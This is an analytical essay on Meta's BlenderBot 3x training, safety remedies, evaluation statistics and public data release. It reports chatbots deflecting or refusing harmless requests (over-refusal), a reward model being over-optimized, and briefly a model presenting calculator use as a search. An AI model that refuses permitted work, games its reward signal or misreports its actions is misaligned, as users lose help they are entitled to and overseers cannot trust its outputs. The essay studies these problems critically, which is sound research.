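Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at how often a model should generate new replies during training, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They tested both DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on a model with 8 billion parameters, using real users' requests to ChatGPT as prompts. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely.

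The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for the length of answers, was 27.3% before training. DPO on replies generated in advance raised it to 53.2%. When the model generating the replies was updated every ten training steps, the win rate reached 81.6%, and with updates every step it reached 83.1%. GRPO reached 75.2%. Generating replies with the updated model made a bigger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO, which is consistent with the improvement BlenderBot's 3B model showed when it trained on its own replies.

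Lanchantin and colleagues still had a problem with their reward model, which gave longer answers higher scores. Answers grew longer during training, so they corrected for length when choosing the final model. Training only on these chat prompts also lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. For mathematics, they could replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer, but casual conversation has no correct answer to check.

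Meta has since used the repeated cycle in its products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, Meta collected new conversations, updated the reward models, fine-tuned the chatbot on highly rated replies, and then trained it further with DPO and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning step first used a version of DPO and later GRPO. In week-long tests against the previous version, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters.

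Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But another reward model, trained on internal test conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Among people who used the characters, use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized against the first reward model. They now keep win rates below 65% and treat a large difference between the two models' win rates as a warning.

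The exact limit is based largely on one failed version, and people may use a chatbot more for reasons other than the quality of its replies. Still, comparing two reward models takes little effort, and Meta could have taken this precaution with BlenderBot, for example by training a second one on a separate set of crowdworkers' labels and using it only for evaluation.

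## Teaching the model to answer safely

Retraining on good and bad replies improved the 3B model's conversation but didn't make it safer. Xu and colleagues had each version of the model reply to messages from the public trial, then used a safety classifier to count the safe replies. In the most adversarial contexts, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe. After one round of training with the reward model's labels, the share fell to 59.8%.

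The researchers sorted the test contexts into four levels, based on how many messages the website's classifier had flagged in the conversation and how the reward model rated the bot's original reply. Level 0 conversations had no flagged messages, levels 1 and 2 had at least 1% flagged, and level 3 had at least 5%. The reward model had rated the original reply as good at levels 0 and 1, and as bad at levels 2 and 3. Level 3 therefore combines hostile conversations with points where the bot had originally replied badly, and the 3B model was tested without the website's outer safety layers. Visitors to the site saw unsafe replies far less often than these figures might suggest.

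All 28 safety percentages in the experiment are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 contexts per level. The fall from 64.2% to 59.8% would then be a difference of 22 replies, which could be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement Meta wanted.

This is a little surprising, because the reward model had done very well on a separate safety test. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the reward model judges many things besides safety. The other is that it may have labeled some unsafe replies good, and the chatbot learned to imitate them. The first explanation fits the crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers called only about one in 15 of the bot's bad messages inappropriate, so most of the bad examples probably taught the model nothing about offensive language. Testing the second explanation would require reading a sample of the "good" replies from hostile conversations.

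### The remedies in one conversation

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies, all of which added examples to the training data. Most used baked-in safety, which trains the chatbot itself to change the subject when a conversation becomes unsafe. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method because a separate safety classifier needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the classifier out. With baked-in safety, researchers need the classifier only to prepare the training data. When it flags a message, they replace the chatbot's reply with a deflection, which the chatbot learns to imitate.

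An invented conversation shows how the remedies differ. Suppose a user writes that people from Leeds are all thieves, and the bot answers, "I agree, you can't trust any of them." Another user says they are visiting Leeds next week and asks what to see. These are the examples that each remedy would add:

| Remedy | Context | Reply in the example | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize unsafe replies | The insult | "I agree, you can't trust any of them." | Less likely |
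| One fixed deflection | The insult | "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" | More likely |
| Deflections that name the topic | The insult | "Talking about Leeds in this context seems to be a sensitive subject", then an offer to change the subject | More likely |
| Deflections also penalized in safe contexts | The insult | A deflection that names Leeds | More likely |
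| | The travel question | A deflection | Less likely |

The researchers used a program to pick out an entity, such as a person or place, from the last message. They inserted this entity as the topic in one of several templates so that the deflections varied. They used the Cringe loss for examples that the model should avoid.

The results for all versions were as follows. Every remedy started from the version in the second row.

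| Version | Reward-model score | Word-overlap F1 | Safe, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies penalized | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| One fixed deflection | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
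| Deflections that name the topic | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Deflections also penalized in safe contexts | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| The same, with unsafe replies penalized | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Using only a penalty for unsafe replies was the worst remedy. It returned safety at level 3 to about where the original model had been, and it damaged ordinary conversation so badly that word-overlap F1 fell to 12.27. Xu and colleagues found that the model often wrote incoherent messages, and they suggest that it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. In the Leeds conversation, it would learn not to agree with the insult but would not be shown a suitable reply. The Cringe loss does promote alternatives, but they come from the model itself and may be poor in such a conversation.

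### Too many deflections

According to the classifier, the fixed deflection raised safety at level 3 to 99.4%, or three unsafe replies in 500. But the model also changed the subject when nothing was wrong, and its reward-model score fell from 90.4% to 39.7%.

The paper doesn't report how often the model deflected, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If the reward model rejected every deflection and scored the other replies as before, deflections would make up about 56% of all replies. The share would be higher if the reward model accepted some of them. Only about a quarter of the website's conversations were adversarial, so the model would quite often have deflected harmless messages too, such as a question about what to see in Leeds.

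Xu and colleagues think the message appeared too often in the training data and was too loosely connected to the context. A model can learn that a sentence is a likely reply without learning when to use it. Their earlier experiments suggest that the proportion of deflection examples also matters. For *Recipes for Safety*, they trained a 2.7B-parameter chatbot on a different fixed deflection in several proportions. On friendly conversations between crowdworkers, it used the deflection in no more than 2.3% of its replies. A fixed message can therefore work reasonably well in easy conversations, and some of the damage in the later experiment may have come from giving the deflections too much weight.

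Rougher conversations also caused more trouble in 2020, when the researchers trained another version to deflect by suggesting a random new topic and tested it on prompts from Reddit. As they raised the weight of the deflection examples from 0.3 to 1.5, the share of replies a classifier flagged as unsafe fell from 5.6% to 0.9%, but the share of deflections rose from 12.6% to 66.1%. The classifier flagged only 16.5% of the replies people had written on Reddit, so the chatbot was probably deflecting many messages it could have answered.

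Naming the topic in the deflection greatly reduced the damage in the BlenderBot experiment. The reward-model score returned to 87.7% with no loss of safety, but word-overlap F1 regained only about half of what it had lost with the fixed deflection. The model may have deflected much less often, or the reward model may have given higher scores to deflections that sounded relevant. Counting the deflections, as *Recipes for Safety* had done, would have settled this.

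The last step was to penalize deflections in safe contexts. The reward-model score returned to 90.4%, the same as before any safety training, and F1 recovered to 17.18, only 0.30 below its level before that training. Safety at level 3 was 99.6%. The model now had examples of when to deflect and when to answer normally, which neither the fixed deflection nor the topic names had provided.

Xu and colleagues also penalized unsafe replies in this version and describe the result as slightly better still. The gain in safety was tiny, probably one fewer unsafe reply at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. F1 rose by 0.17, but the reward-model score fell by 1.6 percentage points. On this evidence, the two versions are about equally good.

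### Updating the safety classifier

Meta also used the crowdworkers' labels from the public trial to retrain the separate safety classifier. Xu and colleagues compared the old and new versions by their F1 score for unsafe messages, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags).

| Test data | Old classifier | New classifier |
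|---|---|---|
| Messages from the BlenderBot 3 website | 51.42 | 98.44 |
| Crowdworkers' attempts to provoke chatbots | 80.48 | 80.49 |
| Toxic comments from Wikipedia | 83.96 | 84.36 |
| Ordinary offensive messages by crowdworkers | 93.64 | 93.84 |
| Messages crowdworkers wrote to fool a classifier | 86.21 | 78.71 |

The improvement on the website's messages is large, but the comparison favours the new classifier. Xu and colleagues point out that the old classifier had screened the bot's replies during the trial, so the unsafe bot replies left in the data were ones it had missed.

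Suppose the bot had written 100 unsafe replies and the old classifier had caught 90. Only the other ten would have reached users and entered the data. The old classifier would score zero on those ten, and a new one that caught nine would look much better, even if it missed many of the 90 that the old one had caught. The old classifier actually scored well above zero, perhaps because the test also included users' messages, which stayed in the data whether or not it flagged them. A fair comparison would run both classifiers on everything the bot wrote, including the replies that users never saw.

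Unlike the old classifier, the new one had also trained on labeled messages from the website. That is an advantage for a product with the same kind of visitors and a good reason to retrain, but it doesn't show that the new classifier is better at recognizing unsafe language in general. Its score hardly changed on three of the other four tests.

The new classifier's F1 fell by 7.5 points on messages written to fool a classifier. Xu and colleagues overlook this result when they say that safety on the standard public datasets was unaffected. We can't tell from F1 alone whether the new classifier missed more unsafe messages or wrongly flagged more safe ones. If the old classifier had equal precision and recall, and the whole drop came from missed messages, the share of unsafe messages missed would have doubled from about 14% to 28%. The drop matters for a public chatbot because these messages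 resemble what a determined troll might write.

### The classifier as judge

Like the reward model, the updated classifier helped choose the training examples for the 3B models and then scored the results. If it missed a certain kind of insult, the training data would contain no deflections for it, and the evaluation would count replies that repeated it as safe, so the models could have this flaw despite their near-perfect scores.

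In 2020, the same group's *Recipes for Safety* had warned that a chatbot with an outer safety classifier "will appear to be perfect" if the same classifier judges it, and had recommended human judges for such systems. The researchers considered automatic scoring reasonable for chatbots that had no classifier running beside them, which would include the 3B models. But in 2020 they had scored the baked-in models with a different classifier from the one that prepared those models' training data.

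The automatic results looked better than people's judgements, even with a different classifier. On Reddit prompts, baked-in training reduced the share of flagged replies from 10.0% to 0.9%. On 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots, it raised the share of replies that human judges rated safe from 55.0% to 75.6%. These prompts were much harder, so the two results aren't directly comparable. When the same safety classifier was used as an outer filter, without baked-in training, judges rated 87.2% of replies safe.

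The 3B results are probably real, because a polite deflection is safer than agreeing with an insult. If the model deflected nearly every hostile message, nearly all of its replies would be inoffensive, whichever classifier was used. The doubtful cases are those in which it didn't deflect. Deflecting can also be the wrong response, for example when someone mentions wanting to hurt themselves. That person needs something better than an invitation to change the subject, but a classifier for offensive language would probably count the invitation as safe.

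An independent test would need people to judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Testing two versions on 500 hard contexts would require labeling 1,000 messages, few compared with the roughly 23,000 that Meta had already paid crowdworkers to label. The test would also need contexts that neither classifier had selected, and new conversations in which people could respond to the deflections and try another approach.

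More recent work supports using several judges. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge the replies of 21 openly available chatbots. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each chatbot refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990), but much less on how often it gave harmful answers (0.356). For one chatbot on one test, their estimates of the rate of harmful answers were 0.11% and 1.12%. A safety score from a single automatic judge can therefore depend heavily on what that judge counts as harmful.

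### Refusals of harmless requests since

Newer language models have a similar problem, which researchers call over-refusal. Safety training can make them reject harmless requests that contain alarming words, as when someone asks how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the wording of refusals in the training data contributes to models refusing harmless questions. They trained several models on the same harmful requests but varied the replies. When the replies began with a standard apology and refusal, followed by an explanation, an 8-billion-parameter model answered only 39% of harmless questions that sounded alarming. It answered 71% when the replies omitted the standard opening, and 80% when the explanations also named the particular danger, such as counterfeiting money.

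This is close to what Xu and colleagues found with fixed and topic-naming deflections and supports their view that repeated stock phrases are part of the problem. The change made the model slightly less safe. On two tests with harmful requests, it complied 2% of the time with the standard replies and 4% to 5% with the most specific explanations. Kim and Kim's explanations also included why a request was harmful. BlenderBot's templates only inserted a name, so BlenderBot might learn from them that Leeds itself is a sensitive subject.

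Penalizing deflections in safe contexts should counteract this, but how well it works may depend on which contexts the researchers choose. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests and mixed in about 22,000 general harmless examples to keep it helpful. The model then refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. They replaced the general examples with only 248 harmless ones that closely matched the harmful requests. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. The refusal rate on the same mathematics problems fell to 0.99%.

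The matched examples also weakened the model's defences somewhat. On one set of harmful requests, the share that it failed to refuse rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. It also still refused 59% of the harmless requests in the hardest test, so the matching didn't remove the problem. (Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a fairly crude measure.)

For BlenderBot, the equivalent would be to pair the insult about Leeds with the travel question. Xu and colleagues penalized deflections in safe contexts but don't say that they matched those contexts to the unsafe ones. They also didn't test the model separately on harmless messages about sensitive subjects. Their scores show that the model stopped deflecting most ordinary conversation, but someone with a sincere question about religion or racism might still have had trouble getting an answer.

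A model can refuse few harmless requests and also give few harmful answers. Across the 21 models Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B did much worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. These models were trained differently, though, and a developer who adjusts the training of a single model can still face a trade-off, as Xue and colleagues did.

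Some leading models of 2026 still refused many harmless requests in areas where mistakes could be dangerous. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time. The researchers ran only 12 such prompts, five times each, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also described the trade-off in its own tests. It reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responded safely to most harmful requests. Anthropic also still uses separate classifiers, and it chose to let them block some harmless cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1 because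 the model had become more capable in that area.

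## Results for the full BlenderBot 3x model

Xu and colleagues had compared training methods on the 3B model using automatic scores. For the full 175-billion-parameter model, they asked people to judge the replies. Crowdworkers called 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and visitors to the public site gave the new model more thumbs up. Meta's claim that the new model is also safer is based on a handful of replies.

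### Three rounds of training

Like BlenderBot 3, BlenderBot 3x started from the general language model OPT-175B and was trained on crowdworker datasets, the same ones used for its predecessor. Xu and colleagues added the messages from the public trial and used the Cringe loss to make bad replies less likely. They ran three rounds, one more than with the 3B model.

The reward model and the updated safety classifier labeled the training examples. The researchers left out good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages, and they corrected details such as capitalization where they could.

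For the second round, they added the rules to catch repetition and poor punctuation that the reward model had missed. They also accepted a label only if its probability was above 80%, so a reply with a 70% chance of being good would no longer count as either a good or a bad example. The paper mentions no further changes for the third round, which presumably kept both measures. Because the second round introduced new replies, new rules and a stricter threshold at once, its results can't show which of them helped.

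The paper doesn't say that Meta used baked-in safety at this scale. It refers to the general method for learning from feedback, which didn't include training the model to deflect unsafe messages, so the near-perfect safety scores of the best 3B versions can't be assumed to apply to BlenderBot 3x. From the description, Meta seems to have simply used unsafe replies as bad examples. That resembles the method that worked worst on the 3B model, where it often led to incoherent messages. The full model's conversation didn't get worse in the same way, perhaps because a larger model can produce better alternatives to the words it learns to avoid.

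### What crowdworkers thought of the replies

For the main test, Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 213 conversations from the public trial, using only contexts judged safe. Each version of the model generated replies, which crowdworkers labeled in the same way as the original messages.

| Judgement | BlenderBot 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (BlenderBot 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
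| Ignores the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. More than half of this improvement came from replies that stayed on topic and responded to what the user had just said. A drop in inappropriate replies accounted for only about a tenth of it, and their share didn't change in the first round.

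Nonsensical replies became more common at first and fell below their original level only in the third round. In the second round, crowdworkers also classed more faults as "other". Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may have started making mistakes that are harder to describe. These faults mostly disappeared in the third round.

Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't say how many replies the crowdworkers judged. They must have judged more than one per conversation, because one repetitive reply out of 213 would be 0.5%, and the table has a figure of 0.2%. Each model's full set of percentages would require at least about 690 replies, or roughly three per conversation.

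Assuming 690 replies for each model, the standard error of the difference in good replies is

√(0.853 × 0.147/690 + 0.944 × 0.056/690)

which is about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement then runs from 6 to 12 points. But this treats every reply as independent, and some conversations are harder than others for any model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends correcting for such groups. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

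In the worst case, the replies in each conversation would be all good or all bad, so each conversation would count as one observation. Even with only 213 observations per model, the interval would widen to between 3 and 15 points, so the overall improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The results for the separate rounds are less certain. The gains in the first two, of 3.4 and 2.2 points, are within the margin of error even if every reply is independent. The early rise in nonsensical replies is only about ten in 690, so it could easily be chance too. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, which can give a narrower margin because many of the same questions are hard for both models. Xu and colleagues could have done this, since the models replied to the same sample of conversations, but they published only the totals.

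These margins account only for chance. Xu and colleagues kept the 213 conversations out of the reward model's training data, but they don't say whether the chatbot was trained on them. If it was, it might have done better on them than on new ones. Crowdworkers doing the same task had also supplied the reward model's most useful labels, so the new model had in effect learned what such people like. A test with the public was a useful check on both points.

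### What visitors thought

The paper gives only percentages for the public test, which covered 957 conversations with the two models. The numbers in brackets are estimates that assume the conversations were split evenly between the models and that each conversation had about 12 bot messages, as in the main collection. Each model would then have sent around 5,800 messages.

| Users' rating | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
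|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2.12% (123) | 3.47% (201) |
| Thumbs down | 1.63% (95) | 1.40% (81) |
| – off topic | 0.67% (39) | 0.30% (17) |
| – nonsensical | 0.38% (22) | 0.52% (30) |
| – repetitive | 0.15% (9) | 0.26% (15) |
| – inappropriate | 0.15% (9) | 0.07% (4) |
| – other | 0.29% (17) | 0.26% (15) |

Of the replies that users rated, the share with a thumbs up rose from 57% to 71%. That increase is too large to be due to chance, unless a few visitors gave many of the thumbs up. The fall in thumbs down was about 14 clicks out of thousands of messages, which could be due to chance.

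Users and crowdworkers both found that the new model went off topic less often, but users flagged more of its replies as nonsensical or repetitive. Xu and colleagues point out that these numbers are small, and the increases could be chance. They could also reflect a real difference between the two tests. Crowdworkers saw short stretches of conversations that BlenderBot 3 had already held with users, while users of the new model talked to it from the start and had more opportunity to notice it repeating itself.

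Both chatbots in the comparison had the same base model and ran behind the same updated safety classifier, so the difference between them came from the new data and training, not from a better filter. Xu and colleagues say the gap in inappropriate replies would have been larger if BlenderBot 3 had used its original filter. That is plausible, but the ratings don't show it. Users flagged 0.15% of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate with the new filter, compared with 0.10% in the main collection with the old one.

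That difference may be chance, or different kinds of people may have visited at different times. The paper doesn't say whether the two models were online at the same time or whether Meta assigned visitors to them at random. Different audiences could explain some of the increase in thumbs up, because ratings depend on the audience. In the main collection, users liked 2.6% of the bot's messages in standard conversations but only 1.5% in adversarial ones.

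### Safer in challenging situations?

Xu and colleagues say in the paper and on the project page that BlenderBot 3x gives "safer responses in challenging situations". The crowdworker test can't support this, because it used only contexts judged to be safe. It could show at most that the new model is less likely to say something offensive when nobody has provoked it.

Even the fall in inappropriate replies from 1.3% to 0.4% may be due to chance. Each model gave 690 replies, so the number of inappropriate ones fell from nine to three. If the two models were equally likely to produce them, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 15% of the time.

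The usual formula for a confidence interval also works badly for such rare events. For BlenderBot 3x's three inappropriate replies, it gives a range from slightly below zero to 0.9%, although a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson intervals are 0.7% to 2.5% for BlenderBot 3 and 0.1% to 1.3% for BlenderBot 3x, so they overlap.

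In the public test, users flagged about nine of the old model's messages as inappropriate and about four of the new model's. The published percentages would also fit a test with about half as many messages, in which case the counts would be only five and two. Some visitors to the site were hostile, so the test probably included challenging conversations, but Xu and colleagues don't report them separately. The flags are also unreliable. In the main collection, crowdworkers judged nearly half of the replies that users had called inappropriate to be good.

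BlenderBot 3x did better on both tests, so it is probably somewhat safer. But the only results for hostile contexts come from the 3B versions, where a classifier judged the responses and the safest versions had learned to deflect.

Meta AI already had a suitable test for the full model. Before the launch, it had used automatic checks that flagged 21.7% of BlenderBot 3's replies to unsafe messages. Xu and colleagues report no such result for BlenderBot 3x. Using such messages would also have required fewer judgements. A test needs about 1,600 independent replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.3% to 0.4%, but only about 180 for a fall from 21.7% to half that rate.

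### How developers test this now

Developers still replay old conversations with a new model, now on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts various kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check their forecasts. BlenderBot 3x's two tests could have served the same purpose, but the first left out unsafe contexts, so its rates weren't forecasts for the public site.

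Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They compared the replays with tests on difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, they looked at cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

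OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the replay forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which concerned a model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

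Difficult prompts are still needed to test how a model behaves under pressure. OpenAI published separate results for GPT-5.6 on conversations chosen to be hard, and warned that the error rates didn't represent average use. When it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios, it cited challenging requests from real use and from people who deliberately tried to provoke the model. A similar comparison between BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x would have tested Meta's claim directly.

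### The comparison with Llama

Xu and colleagues also tried base models from Llama, a newer family of language models that Meta had released in February 2023. They fine-tuned two versions, with 30 billion and 65 billion parameters, on the datasets that BlenderBot 3 had used, and gave the models' replies to crowdworkers.

| Judgement | BlenderBot 3 (OPT, 175B) | Llama 30B | Llama 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
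| Good | 85.3% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Ignores the last message | 3.6% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

BlenderBot 3x scored 94.4%, but much of its lead over the two Llama versions could come from training on conversations from the public trial, which neither of them had done. BlenderBot 3 is the fairer comparison, and at 85.3% it still did clearly better than both Llama versions.

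This is surprising given Llama's results elsewhere. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13B version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, and that the 65B version was competitive with a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Xu and colleagues suggest that OPT may have had an advantage in casual conversation because its pretraining data included Reddit discussions, while Llama's data didn't focus on dialogue. The difference in size may also have contributed.

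The test conversations may have favoured OPT too. They came from the BlenderBot website, so most of the earlier bot messages were from BlenderBot 3. A model with the same base and fine-tuning could continue in the same style more easily than a different model taking over halfway through. Meta had also developed its fine-tuning for OPT, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted it for Llama.

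The result is therefore weak evidence about which base model is better in general, or even which would make the better chatbot after training on the public conversations. Xu and colleagues would have had to give Llama the same three rounds of training to find out.

The results for the Llama versions also suggest that little can be concluded from the rates of inappropriate replies. Llama 30B had the fewest good replies in the test and had learned nothing from the public trial, but only 0.6% of its replies were inappropriate. That is less than half of BlenderBot 3's rate and close to the 0.4% for BlenderBot 3x.

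## The public release of the conversations

Meta published the website's conversations together with the BlenderBot 3x paper in June 2023. On the project page, Xu and colleagues count over 353,000 conversations, about 6.2 million messages and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The paper's introduction gives the same totals, but its section on the release gives 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback, without explaining the difference. The larger message total is probably right, since Pang and colleagues report 3.1 million messages from each side of the conversations in the data they used.

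About 23,000 of the messages come with crowdworkers' labels. The release also includes the free-text explanations that users typed after a thumbs down. Most of the conversations are with the original BlenderBot 3, but some are with other variants of the model.

The experiments in the paper used 227,637 of the conversations, with 5.2 million messages. Subtracting these from the totals for the public release leaves about 125,000 conversations with almost twice as many user messages as bot messages, which is hardly possible when the two take turns. The two sets of totals probably come from different ways of counting, so anyone who uses the data should recount the messages. The remaining conversations also average only about eight messages, compared with 23 in the experimental data. The different counting may explain this too, or later visitors may have lost interest sooner, or Meta may have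 left very short conversations out of the experiments.

### Examples and ready-made subsets

Meta released the data through ParlAI, which turns each conversation into many training examples. Each example's input is the conversation so far, and its target is the next message. If a user writes "I've just adopted a dog", the bot asks what it's called, and the user answers "Biscuit", one example pairs the first message with the bot's question, and another pairs the first two messages with "Biscuit". A field named "label_info" holds further details about the target message. Meta explains these details in a data card, a document that describes a dataset.

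Researchers can train on either the bot's messages or the users'. For each, Meta prepared one set with all the conversations, one with only the messages that crowdworkers had labeled, and one with only conversations in which the user never triggered a safety classifier.

The last of these is stricter about users than the paper's 5% cut-off, because a single flagged user message removes the whole conversation, however long it was. But it ignores flags on the bot's messages, and it uses a different classifier from the one that screened messages on the website. It suits someone who wants polite training data, but it also removes the bot's calm replies to insults.

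This filter works on conversations, while the one Meta used for the 175B model worked on users. To copy Meta's filter, a researcher would need to know which conversations came from the same person. The paper's description of the release doesn't mention any identifier that links a user's conversations.

### Consent and personal details

Besides accepting the site's terms, users could decide whether to share each conversation with the sharing checkbox. On the project page, Xu and colleagues write that the data came from people who "chose to share", but in the paper they write that users could "elect to not share" particular conversations, which suggests that sharing may have been the default.

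Many people never change a default setting, so a box that users had to tick would be better evidence of consent than one they had to untick. Either way, the box was always visible and came with a link to a page about how Meta would release the data, so users had a fair chance to refuse.

The terms banned personal information, and Meta also used software to remove identifying details before showing the messages to crowdworkers, training on them or releasing them. Xu and colleagues don't name the software or report how often it failed.

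Such software can recognize most email addresses and phone numbers by their form. Names are harder, because many of them, such as Rose and Grant, are also ordinary words. Details that identify someone only in combination are harder still. If a user writes that she is the only vet in a particular village and has just got divorced, her neighbours would know who she was, even though the message contains no name or number. Users can also reveal things about friends and relatives who never visited the site or gave consent. Because BlenderBot could remember what users told it and bring it up later, a detail the software missed could appear in several messages.

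How much people disclose probably depends on the service. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in two other released collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, warns that the way WildChat collects data may encourage people to use the service for sensitive or disallowed tasks. BlenderBot's visitors had less reason to paste in a private letter or a medical report, since the bot offered conversation rather than help with documents, but small talk about family, work and health can also reveal personal information.

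Meta could have measured the remaining risk by having people read a random sample of the cleaned messages. The sample would need to be large, because even if they found no personal details in 1,000 user messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 9,000 of the 3.1 million user messages. Crowdworkers rated the quality of 7,172 user messages after the cleaning, but Xu and colleagues don't say whether the workers noticed any personal details.

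*WildChat* (2024) shows the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Its collection of ChatGPT conversations includes each user's state, country and hashed IP address, a code that replaces the internet address. Researchers can use these codes to link conversations that probably came from the same person, which they would need to do to filter out trolls. But if one of those conversations reveals who the person is, the others can be linked to that person too.

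### What researchers can still get

Xu and colleagues invite other researchers to use the conversations, but they don't name a licence for them in the paper or on the project page. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists ParlAI's code under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A software licence doesn't automatically cover a dataset, so a company that wanted to train a product on the conversations would first have to settle which terms apply to them. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a later collection, has its own licence agreement, and *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) states that its use of the data followed those terms.

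Meta seems not to have released the retrained model. In August 2022, Meta AI had promised to release updated versions of the model as well as the data. But neither the paper nor the project page lists BlenderBot 3x's weights among the releases, and ParlAI's own list describes the project as a data release.

Outside researchers could still repeat some of the small-scale experiments, because Meta had already released the original 3B model, and it published the code for the Cringe loss alongside the new data. The researchers would first have to train their own reward model, since the paper doesn't list Meta's among the releases either. Without the weights, they can't test the full BlenderBot 3x on hostile messages, which Meta could have done.

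Meta archived ParlAI's code on 3 November 2023, about five months after the release, according to a notice on ParlAI's *General Discussions* page. People can still read and copy the code, but its developers no longer update it when the software it depends on changes. ParlAI normally downloads a dataset the first time someone uses it, so access to the conversations also depends on Meta keeping the files online. The released conversations stop in January 2023, and Xu and colleagues don't say how long the chatbot's website stayed open after that.

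### Whether it was the first of its kind

On the project page, Meta describes the release as, as far as it knows, "the first data of its kind that can be used by the community". In the same sentence, Meta says the release is an order of magnitude larger than existing ones, so it knew there were others.

An earlier collection, ShareGPT, contains ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share through a browser extension (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026). Researchers used it to train a chatbot called Vicuna. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that Vicuna's public demo supplied conversations for LMSYS-Chat-1M from April 2023, so ShareGPT was in use at least two months before Meta's release. Pang and colleagues credit both a 2022 Meta paper and the 2023 release with publishing BlenderBot conversations.

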